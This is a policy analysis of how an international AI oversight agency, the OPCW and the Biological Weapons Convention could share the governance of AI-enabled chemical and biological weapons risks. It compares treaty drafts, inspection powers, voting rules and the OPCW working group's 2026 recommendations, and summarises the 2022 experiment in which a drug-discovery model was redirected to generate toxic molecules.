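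Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and either could veto decisions of the technical body. The technical body's head could tighten the limits alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. This solves the problem raised in the Nordic appeal, the absence of the two leading AI powers, by leaving nearly every other country without a vote.

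The commentary treats both weapons treaties as models for procedure. The review conferences, held every three years, resemble those of the BWC, and the challenge inspections, which members can request at a suspected site, come from the CWC. According to Wasil and colleagues, a CWC member cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft is weaker on this point because its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The inspected country must also accept the individual inspectors.

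The two designs whose terms are easiest to compare are the governance organisation and the MIRI draft.

| | Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | Scher and colleagues: MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for oversight | Advanced systems that pose global risks; silent on numbers | Computing power: monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
| Powers | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor | Approve, pause or ban training; inspect sites; track chips; restrict research |
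| Voting rule | Silent | Consensus of the United States and China, each with a veto |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Named among the risks | Biological weapons named in the commentary; articles silent |
| CWC and BWC | Mentioned as separate measures and as lessons on verification | Cited as precedents in the commentary; articles silent |
| Task for the OPCW | Silent | Silent |

### How weapons would enter the agency's work

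The MIRI articles mention neither chemical nor biological weapons, but an agency that followed them would probably have to deal with both. Officials can use computing power only to decide which models to examine. To find out what a model can do, they have to test it, and Article XIII lets the technical body do so. The official purpose of the tests is to see whether the limits need changing. In their notes, Scher and colleagues expect the tests to check that models are not becoming "dangerously capable in specific domains".

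They do not name those domains, but biology would be hard to leave out. An AI that could destroy humanity would need some means of doing it, and an engineered pathogen is one of the most obvious. A test for superintelligence, as the draft defines it, therefore has to cover some biology. The argument is weaker for chemistry, since a chemical attack kills mainly where someone releases the substance. But testers often group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Scher and colleagues do the same when they suggest that the United States could work with China now on evaluation standards for all four, with biological weapons as their example. AI companies and national testing institutes already run tests in these fields, and a new agency would probably begin with their methods.

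Article IV allows the technical body to pause a training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". If the body tests a model partway through training and finds that it gives a skilled biologist real help in making a virus spread more easily, officials must decide how much help is worrisome. That decision will set a capability threshold for biological weapons, which the agency's founding states never discussed. To defend the decision, officials will need virologists, test questions and secure storage for the answers.

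In this way the agency would take on three of the six tasks in a chemical and biological weapons mandate: setting standards, testing models and holding dangerous information. It would not take on the other three by the same means, because testing a model does not require anyone to rule on what the BWC means, search a laboratory or help a country after an attack.

The MIRI draft is badly suited to handling dangerous biological information. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering, while other members may receive only a summary of test results. The rule makes sense for two rivals who each suspect the other of hiding chips, but it would also send both governments the full details of the virus finding, whether or not they needed them. The draft has rules to protect trade secrets and state secrets, but officials could not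 withhold a hazardous result from either power.

Drafters could try to avoid this by excluding chemistry and biology from the agency's tests, but the only international body with access to unreleased models would then ignore one of the main ways people might misuse them. Requiring the agency to refer suspicious results to the weapons institutions would be better, but the agency would still need enough expertise to recognise them, and the BWC has no technical body that could receive them.

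The accidental mandate would also have odd gaps. Article VIII protects research on specialised applications, including drug discovery, and Article IV allows the technical body to exempt medical technology from the limits on training. Many biological models use too little computing power to reach the thresholds anyway. The agency might therefore examine a chatbot's knowledge of toxins closely but never examine a program that designs them.

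### The comparison with the atomic energy agency

Scher and colleagues take many of their procedures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and Ho and colleagues name it as a precedent. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024. Its board of 35 governments can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone. According to Wasil and colleagues, countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the board's seats, and all the members elect the other 22. Such a board is a more promising model than a council of two for an AI agency that has to satisfy both the leading powers and other countries.

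The comparison is much less helpful for inspection. IAEA inspections work because a bomb needs a physical material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing it takes large and expensive plants. Inspectors can therefore keep accounts of how much material enters a site, how much leaves and how much should remain, and the accounts won't balance if enough plutonium disappears. They also use cameras and seals to make sure that nobody moves the material between visits. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

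A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in a computer file. If a thief copies the file, the original remains, so an inventory check would not detect the theft. Once a developer publishes the file, nobody can recall it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI ceiling and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using the released models.

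Biological knowledge can spread without anything going missing, since a scientific paper stays in the library however many people read it. Biological material is also hard to account for because, unlike plutonium, a few stolen cells can be grown into a large stock. An agency modelled on the IAEA could count laboratories or fermenters, but it could not tell from material accounts that a weapon was missing.

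Even nuclear accounts cover only the sites that inspectors know about. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work that the IAEA had not found, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

### Counting chips instead

Supporters of an IAEA for AI can reply that inspectors could count the chips that produce model weights instead of the weights themselves. Advanced AI chips are expensive physical objects with a very short supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements that control hardware, including the MIRI draft, and seven of them provide for on-site inspectors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits.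 Inspectors at those few firms could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible and think inspectors could also keep control of chips in declared facilities.

Finding chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings that house only about three million, or 15 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence services could surely do better. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and the MIRI limit for undeclared chips is 16. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and that clusters below 100 may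 be quite difficult to find.

Counting training operations also becomes less useful over time. Better methods have cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to about a third each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after a little more than four years, and a developer could reach it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on more efficient training. But inspectors would then have to check on people and ideas, which are harder to monitor than physical objects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for doing this. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. That may be practical for the leading AI companies, which by its count have about 5,000 technical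 staff, but far more people know enough microbiology to be useful to a weapons programme.

Chip counts could still reduce chemical and biological risk. If each generation of general-purpose models gives attackers more help, a limit on large training runs would also limit that help, and governments could demand safeguards at declared data centres. This benefit depends on states agreeing to the limit before models become dangerously helpful.

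The method works less well once a capable model exists. The MIRI draft restricts training but lets operators continue to run existing models. One way to enforce this is to connect the chips with slow cables, which makes large-scale training impractical but still lets the chips run existing models. An inspector who found no forbidden training at such a site could correctly approve it while a customer was using the same chips to plan the production of a toxin. To catch that customer, someone would have to monitor what people ask the model. Many companies already do this on their own services, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete the monitoring is.

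## The OPCW and AI-designed chemicals

Someone who gets a recipe for a poison from an AI model still has to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and use it. The OPCW already deals with those later steps. It has inspectors, laboratories and a treaty that nearly every state has joined, which makes it the strongest existing candidate to take over the chemical part of an AI agency's work. But governments finished negotiating its powers in 1992, with army stockpiles and chemical plants in mind, and gave it no authority over software.

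### Declarations, inspections and investigations

Each year members tell the OPCW which sites make, process, use or trade significant amounts of the chemicals on the CWC's three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, sulphur mustard and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Members also declare large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

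In 2025 OPCW inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They inspected 130 plants for unlisted chemicals, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 11 Schedule 1 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites, so they already look well beyond the scheduled chemicals. A plant that made an AI-designed poison in bulk might be inspected, but the inspectors would have to recognise a molecule they had never seen. A small laboratory working on the same molecule would probably have nothing to declare.

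A member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the suspected country cannot refuse it. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote within twelve hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's 29 years. Governments have preferred to ask one another for explanations through the Council, which is politically easier.

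When somebody appears to have used a toxic chemical as a weapon, the OPCW can send teams to collect samples, interview witnesses and study documents. In Syria it can also name those responsible, because members voted in 2018 to give it that task. In January 2026 its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. In other countries, members decide case by case whether to allow such an inquiry. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, told the Council in a March 2026 statement about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that his secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

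The same rule would apply to a report that an AI model helps untrained people make a nerve agent. The secretariat could read the report and brief members, but it could not open an inquiry, and there would be no attack to investigate.

### Votes, staff and money

Each of the OPCW's 193 members has one vote in the annual Conference. Members try to decide by consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance. The Council's 41 members come from five regional groups and serve for two years. The Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its full membership, to decide a matter of substance. No country has a permanent veto. The United States and China were both on the Council in March 2026, while Russia attended as an observer, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). This voting system is fairer to smaller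 countries than a council of two, and its decisions are harder to block than those of the UN Security Council.

The secretariat employs roughly 500 people. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat who became director-general in July 2026, told the Conference on 23 November that members had not paid about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. The Russian state agency TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of funds* (2026) reports that she asked every division to pause operational activities from that date. Late payments had already forced the secretariat to draw €3 million from its reserves the year before. Members that cannot fund the existing inspections on time would have to find new money before the OPCW could take on AI models.

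### Rules for confidential information

Companies accept inspections partly because the CWC has a confidentiality annex. Officials sort sensitive information into three classes, from restricted to highly protected, and show it only to colleagues who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general described the aim as a balance in which members disclose enough to show that they comply and the OPCW respects their "legitimate concerns about sensitive information".

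These rules suit a chemical company's trade secrets, but they would protect a dangerous test result from an AI model less well, because members are entitled to the data they need to judge one another's compliance, and the Council can widen that right. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders and learned that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier. Arias sent every member his note to Syria about the missing cylinders, as a 2013 Council decision required. That was sensible, since the other members had a right to know. But if a similar rule covered a file on molecules that a model had proposed as nerve agents, the secretariat would have to send the file to 193 governments.

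An archive of AI-designed agents would also give hackers another reason to attack the OPCW. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the secretariat blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign. Arias warned that a successful attack of this kind could expose confidential information or give the intruders full control of the OPCW's systems.

### The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022

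The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that uses machine learning to search for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the weapons treaties. To prepare, the company's scientists ran an experiment they had not considered before. They published the result with two weapons-control specialists as *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022).

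The company already had a generative model that proposed molecules and other models that scored them. The score normally rewarded a useful effect on a disease and penalised predicted toxicity. The researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity and ran the system on the company's own server. In less than six hours, the system produced about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. These included the nerve agent VX and other known warfare agents, although the training data had not included these nerve agents. Many of the other molecules were new, and the scoring model predicted that some would be more toxic than known agents.

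Nobody made any of these molecules, so the figure of 40,000 shows how fast the software works but not how many of the molecules would harm anyone. The toxicity scores were predictions, and the models that make them are least reliable for molecules unlike those they were trained on. Some of the molecules might have been impossible to make, or might have broken down soon afterwards. Even if a prediction were correct, most of the work of producing a weapon would remain. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of its working group on the subject, lists what has historically held back illicit production: hands-on experience of fixing failed reactions and making larger amounts, access to ingredients, and specialised equipment. A weapon also needs some way of reaching its victims.

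Still, the experiment showed that a small team could use a commercial medical tool to search for harmful chemicals with very little effort. The list included known agents, which suggests that the scores were somewhat informative.

Chemists can also find new poisons without AI. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South and Central American frog. Laboratories have made it since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but researchers gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with epibatidine, which is not on any of the schedules. Arias replied that the CWC covers any such use and that the BWC could apply as well. The five governments asked Russia for an explanation through the Council,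 which forwarded the request and kept the matter on its agenda. The CWC clearly covered the poisoning under the general purpose criterion, but routine inspections would have been unlikely to prevent it.

### Later work on making chemicals

Much of the later research covers how to make molecules as well as how to design them. Synthesis-planning tools work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and suggest a route between them. The OPCW's working group concluded that such tools can lower technical barriers and save time, and that some suppliers do little or nothing to check who their users are.

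Automated laboratories could also change who can do experiments. In a cloud laboratory, the customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry them out at the provider's site. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 organisations that offer this. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last one. The working group expects this automation to reduce the need for practical skill. It also warned that authorities who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss some of the activity, because the user may never buy or handle either.

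It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. A 2025 review of self-driving laboratories by Tobias and Wahab, which the working group cites, found the safety and security concerns manageable as long as people remained accountable and cybersecurity was strong. Cloud laboratories also keep digital records and have staff who can refuse a job, unlike a secret workshop. Most of this literature describes what the tools can do for trained users. It does not measure how much they add to what an attacker could already do, and the OPCW group's terms of reference did not include a trial to measure this. So there is good evidence that parts of the work are getting easier, but much less evidence about whether an untrained person could now finish it.

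### From Rabat to the working group

The OPCW's scientific advisers wrote about AI in 2018 and held a workshop on its uses in chemistry in June 2022. In April 2024 Arias met ten outside experts, some of them from IBM and Google DeepMind, according to AiXist (2025), a group that campaigns for CWC measures on AI. From 22 to 24 October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat. Its 190 participants came from governments, industry, universities and other organisations in 46 member states, fewer than a quarter of the total. The OPCW (2025) reported that participants discussed risks and opportunities and stressed that developing countries should share the benefits.

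With British support, the OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge to find new uses for AI in its own work. Using AI is different from overseeing AI that others develop. A better method of identifying an unknown chemical would help inspectors whether or not an AI had designed it, but would not help them evaluate the AI itself.

The OPCW's Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence began a one-year mandate on 1 January 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. The full group met three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. The United States and the European Union paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Despite their differences over AI governance, the United States and China both supported a technical study by the OPCW, to which they already belonged,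 though supporting a study commits them to very little.

### The March 2026 report

The group published its report in March 2026 with 16 recommendations, numbered and sorted into five areas.

| Area | Recommendations | What the OPCW would do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1–2 | Keep assessing AI; follow automated laboratories and test real uses in exercises |
| Outreach | 3–6 | Work with AI safety bodies; list suppliers of synthesis-planning tools; build partnerships with developers, chemists and journals; write a list of warning signs |
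| Verification | 7–9 | Digitise declarations; look for anomalies in them; improve chemical detection |
| Staff and training | 10–14 | Hire AI specialists; build simulations and a secure chatbot; map possible new threats |
| Help for members | 15–16 | Train governments; pair countries experienced in AI with others |

About half of these concern the OPCW's own use of AI. For example, under the plan for declarations, software would turn old and new submissions into searchable data, translate them and extract the important entries, and human experts would check each record. This could help inspectors notice unexplained changes in a country's figures.

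The outreach recommendations apply most directly to AI developers. The secretariat would keep a current list of companies and open-source projects that offer synthesis planning, paying special attention to those open to the public without any checks. It would then tell them about the CWC and encourage better safeguards, such as verifying customers' identities, blocking requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. National authorities would get a list of warning signs, including unusual patterns of queries and interest in toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The OPCW could not penalize a supplier that ignored this advice.

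The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but argued that the organisation could contribute to certification standards for AI in chemistry. Such standards could become useful if national regulators or large customers required them.

Recommendation 14 would have the secretariat use AI to explore chemicals similar to known warfare agents and possible ways to make them that avoid scheduled chemicals. This could show members where the schedules have gaps and help laboratories recognise a new agent before anyone uses it. It would also give the OPCW a collection of dangerous ideas, many of which attackers may not have thought of. Before starting, members would need to agree who may see the results and whether the ordinary right to compliance data applies to them, because sharing the results could spread designs for new weapons.

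### How the leadership and members responded

Arias told the Council that the report still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board and then his own endorsement. He recommended it as up-to-date information and a basis for discussion, but did not promise any new powers. The board's next session was due in May, two months before his successor took over. Peter Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, wrote in their slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, that the group had given scientific advice and that political considerations belonged to the director-general and the members.

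Eighteen delegations spoke about emerging technologies at the March meeting, and the Council took no decision. Germany welcomed the report and a new post of AI adviser, and asked the secretariat for concrete steps (Korczynski, 2026). The European Union offered more voluntary funding (Attas, 2026). India was more cautious. It wanted members to consult on the recommendations first, and to consider their cost and their effect on the secretariat's structure and priorities. It also insisted on human oversight and data security (India, 2026). Governments would probably raise the same concerns more strongly about a plan to inspect AI companies.

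In an October 2025 statement in *Emerging Technology*, before the report came out, US ambassador Shampaine had already stressed the OPCW's technical character. A year later Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting senior official at the US Department of War, said that "super intelligent systems" and automated chemistry were among the technologies "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons. She called for closer collaboration with industry, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. Britain was more willing to revisit how the treaty works. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* asked members to update verification in light of new technology, including at the 2028 CWC review conference.

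### What inspectors could see at an AI company

If a government believed that a company in another country was selling a model that designs nerve agents, a routine inspection would not help, because the company would have no chemicals to declare. The government could in theory request a challenge inspection, but three-quarters of the Council could reject the request as outside the treaty's scope.

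If inspectors did get in, the host country could protect sensitive material unrelated to chemical weapons. The CWC calls this managed access, and its listed measures include covering computer equipment and logging off computer systems. The host would still have to make a reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means. But inspectors have no right to query or test a model, or to read the records of what customers asked. They are trained and equipped to inspect chemicals, and would find little to sample in a data centre.

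The secretariat is also short of AI expertise. Its staff know far more about nerve agents than almost any AI company does, and could judge whether a model's answer was chemically sound. But the working group accepted that many of the important advances happen outside chemistry, and it urged the secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers. One AI adviser is a start, but could not run a testing programme alone.

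### Article VII and national law

Article VII of the CWC offers another route, through the company's own government. Members must prohibit private work on chemical weapons and make it a crime, including for their citizens abroad. The treaty prohibits developing these weapons as well as producing them, so a person who uses a model to design a poison for an attack may have committed an offence before buying any ingredients.

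Developers are harder to hold liable under the ban on assistance. A company that sells a chemistry tool to thousands of customers does not want any of them to misuse it and may never learn that one has. Courts in many countries would probably require proof that the company knew. The case would be stronger against a company that received clear warnings about a customer and kept supplying it.

Governments can act without settling that argument. Article VII requires "necessary measures", and a parliament could decide that these now include duties for AI developers. A law could require tests for dangerous chemical abilities before release, identity checks for users of the most powerful design tools, and reports to the police about suspicious requests. As under the certification proposal, the detailed test results could stay in the country. Arias called national implementation, along with the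 capacity to protect citizens, the most effective preventive measure for all members. The officials who would carry out such laws already meet each year, and in November 2025 more than 200 delegates from 141 members discussed subjects including AI and other emerging technologies.

Good laws in the United States and China alone would also cover much of frontier AI. But each government decides for itself what is necessary. One might demand strict testing while another concludes that its existing criminal code is enough, and customers could move to services in the country with looser rules. National law would also do little about models that developers have already published or about secret state programmes.

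### Decisions that would not need a new treaty

CWC members could reduce these differences by acting together. In 2003 the Conference adopted an action plan on Article VII, with deadlines for members that had not yet passed the necessary laws. In a similar plan, the Conference could ask every member to report its requirements for AI developers whose models have advanced chemical abilities. It could also recommend common minimum safeguards and ask national authorities to tell the secretariat when they find a dangerous model, without sending the hazardous details.

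Members have also interpreted the treaty by vote. In 2021 the Conference decided, by 85 votes to 10, that police use of aerosols containing chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the CWC's exception for law enforcement. It could similarly decide that designing a toxic chemical by computer for hostile use counts as prohibited development. A decision on when an AI developer's help counts as prohibited assistance would be more valuable but much harder to agree on, because companies and their governments would immediately see the legal risk.

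In 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The vote is a precedent for giving the secretariat a new task, but the investigators' access to Syrian territory still depended on the Syrian government. In the Kafr Zeita case, the secretariat thanked the country's new authorities for granting access. A Conference decision could similarly ask the secretariat to assess reports about AI models, but it could not oblige a company to open its systems.

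Adding chemicals to the schedules is slow. After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to list the Novichok family, and the change took effect in June 2020. The process took more than two years even though a Novichok agent had already killed someone. Members could shorten it by listing broad families of molecules instead of single ones, as they have for some nerve agents, but broader families would cover more legitimate chemicals and bring more companies under inspection. Publishing a new entry also reveals which chemicals worry the experts.

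A formal amendment could give inspectors the right to examine models. A majority of all members would have to vote for it at a special conference, with none voting against, so a single government could block it. Given the positions the United States and Russia took in the Security Council, it has almost no chance at present.

The 2028 review conference that Britain mentioned is not an especially promising place for the more modest steps either. The last two review conferences, in 2018 and 2023, ended without an agreed final report because members sought consensus and could not reach it. The annual Conference can vote when consensus fails, and it could adopt a plan on Article VII in any year if two-thirds of those voting supported it.

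## The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without an agency

Governments that want the OPCW to do more about AI can instruct it to. The BWC has no equivalent organisation. It has a small office, an annual meeting that lasted one day in 2025, and a negotiation due to end in December 2026. Its members have tried since the 1990s to build something larger. If the founders of an AI agency left biological weapons to the BWC, they would be relying on these arrangements.

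### The Geneva office and the consensus rule

The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) organises the treaty's meetings, collects members' annual reports, encourages other countries to join and keeps a database of requests for and offers of help. Members created it in 2006 and agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to the unit's own *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). It sits in the UN's disarmament office but is funded entirely by the treaty's members. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern, so the unit presumably has some help beyond its four staff.

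UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, put the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million in September 2024, or about $11,000 per member. The OPCW's budget is roughly €80 million. The European Union has also given the treaty more than €14 million in voluntary funding since 2006, mostly for training and similar help in developing countries, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC*.

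The ISU has no laboratory and no investigators. If a testing institute wrote to it about an AI model that helps a skilled biologist make a virus spread more easily, the staff could forward the letter to the members but would have no mandate to judge it themselves. They would also have trouble keeping the details secret, because every member can access the platform where they store members' restricted reports.

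The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Review conferences take up the large questions. Annual meetings were supposed to handle the budget and other business in between, but Russia has objected every year since 2023 to the terms on which observers take part, so members cannot adopt the rules of procedure that a full meeting needs. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended it for consultations, which lasted 90 minutes instead of the planned 20. The meeting closed that afternoon, having done little more than set the dates for 2026. About a dozen delegations spoke and none openly supported Russia, according to Richard Guthrie's report for CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

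Complaints about breaches have also ended in deadlock. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked for consultations among the treaty's members. These ended without agreement, and Russia took the complaint to the Security Council. Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten Council members abstained.

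### Annual reports that few members read

Members learn about one another mainly through annual reports known as confidence-building measures. The 1986 review conference introduced these reports to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". By 15 April each year, governments should report on their research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. Members last revised the forms substantially in 1991 and made slight changes in 2011, and none of the headings covers computer models.

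Members filed 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). That is about three in five members. By 12 September 2025, they had filed 108 for that year. This is an improvement, since no more than half of the members reported in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. Members have a political duty to report, but it is not legally binding.

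Daniel Feakes, who heads the ISU, gave the members a fuller account in August 2025, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). He said that the number of members that had never filed a report had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that his staff had run 55 training events since 2022 for 1,888 people from 145 member states. That is a lot of work for an office of this size, and it suggests that the BWC can already do one of the six tasks, helping states, on a small scale.

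Far fewer governments use the reports than file them. At a workshop in late 2024, the ISU polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with the treaty. Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' reports, and 29 per cent never did. About 65 per cent of the reports filed by August 2025 were restricted to members, so outside researchers could not study them. Nobody is formally responsible for combining the reports into an overall picture, although 77 per cent of those polled saw value in discussing them together.

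Feakes reminded members that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". A government with a secret weapons programme would leave it out of its report, and no inspector could visit to check. The reports are probably most useful inside the countries that write them, because preparing them makes health and defence ministries that rarely speak to each other compare what they know.

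### The organisation that members nearly created

From 1995 to 2001 an Ad Hoc Group of BWC members negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that would have given the BWC inspectors. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete compromise text in spring 2001. The text provided for an Organisation for the Prohibition of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons, built much like the OPCW, with a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. Officials would have visited some of these sites, and could have investigated a suspected attack or a suspicious facility.

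In July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. It argued that the protocol would not catch a government determined to cheat, and that visits would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and drug companies. Several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, but the group worked by consensus and so came to a halt, as Guthrie recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and members suspended the conference for a year.

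The American objection about cheating had some merit. A fermenter that produces vaccine one month can produce a weapons agent the next, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before visitors arrive. Supporters of the protocol could answer that visits were worthwhile even if they could not prove compliance. Regular declarations and the chance of a visit would have made a secret programme harder to hide and more expensive to run, and the visiting officials would have learned what normal laboratories look like.

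The objection about secrets would come up again in any talks on AI. Developers, many of them American, value their models' weights and training methods at least as highly as drug companies value their cell lines.

If the protocol had entered into force, biological inspectors would by now have years of experience. Like the OPCW, they would have no authority over software, but an AI agency with a worrying test result could consult them.

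### The Working Group

Members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022. The ninth review conference then created a Working Group, open to every member, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven topics, including verification, national laws and help after an attack. The group may recommend legally binding measures. It must also propose two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to organise cooperation and assistance. Developing countries have wanted the cooperation mechanism for decades, and negotiators have kept the texts on the two mechanisms closely matched.

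The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group missed that deadline. Its December 2024 session ended without even a procedural report, according to CBW Events (2025). A year later, delegates had provisionally agreed on about half of the draft when time ran out, and they arranged another session for February 2026. By the last day of that session, they had provisionally agreed on 75 per cent. The group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, warned that what remained "may be the most difficult parts", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

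After the August session, the ISU calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. The figure makes the negotiation look closer to finishing than it is, because it includes wording that delegates had accepted only in informal talks. On the first day of the session, several governments refused to confirm publicly what they had accepted in those talks. Even confirmed paragraphs are not binding until members accept the whole report.

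CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes several recurring disputes. Some governments want every new body to work by consensus, while others object that this would give each member a veto over routine business. Members also disagree about whether the annual meeting, or only the review conference, should be able to make substantive decisions. They have not settled whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether to sell biological equipment abroad, and some importing countries want to challenge their refusals.

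Most delegations broadly supported the draft. The main objections in recent sessions came from Iran and Russia, whose ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. The United States also had objections. It questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification, and it alone refused agreed wording on the geographical and gender balance of scientific experts. It also objected to letting donors that are not members, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for assistance. The Netherlands said it would be unlikely to contribute to the fund if the EU could not.

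Meyer made progress in August by putting the hardest topics aside and sending the others to small, closed groups. India and Norway, for instance, jointly led the talks on sanctions and export restrictions. On the last day Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study a compromise on confidence-building measures, and that afternoon everyone accepted an updated version. But some small delegations had only one person in the room and could not follow several groups at once.

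Five working days remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14 to 16 December is due to set the dates of the tenth review conference, which must take place in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer is looking for parts of the package that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, because anything not put into effect then might have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

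### A scientific committee for the treaty

The science and technology mechanism matters most for AI, since it would give the BWC its first permanent source of technical advice. The draft provides for a Review Group open to all members and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, who would act as individuals. Members' regular contributions would cover the experts' costs. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, as the OPCW's did with AI. A new working group would need 60 days' notice, but its members could agree to meet sooner in urgent cases.

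Members would nominate the experts, the mechanism's chair would assemble a list, and the review conference would adopt it as a package. Somebody must appoint the first chair before the mechanism exists, and CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) suggests a one-off arrangement for this. Delegates agreed in August that the Review Group should report to members every year, with a five-year compilation for the review conference. Annual reports would be just frequent enough for a field in which new AI models appear every few months.

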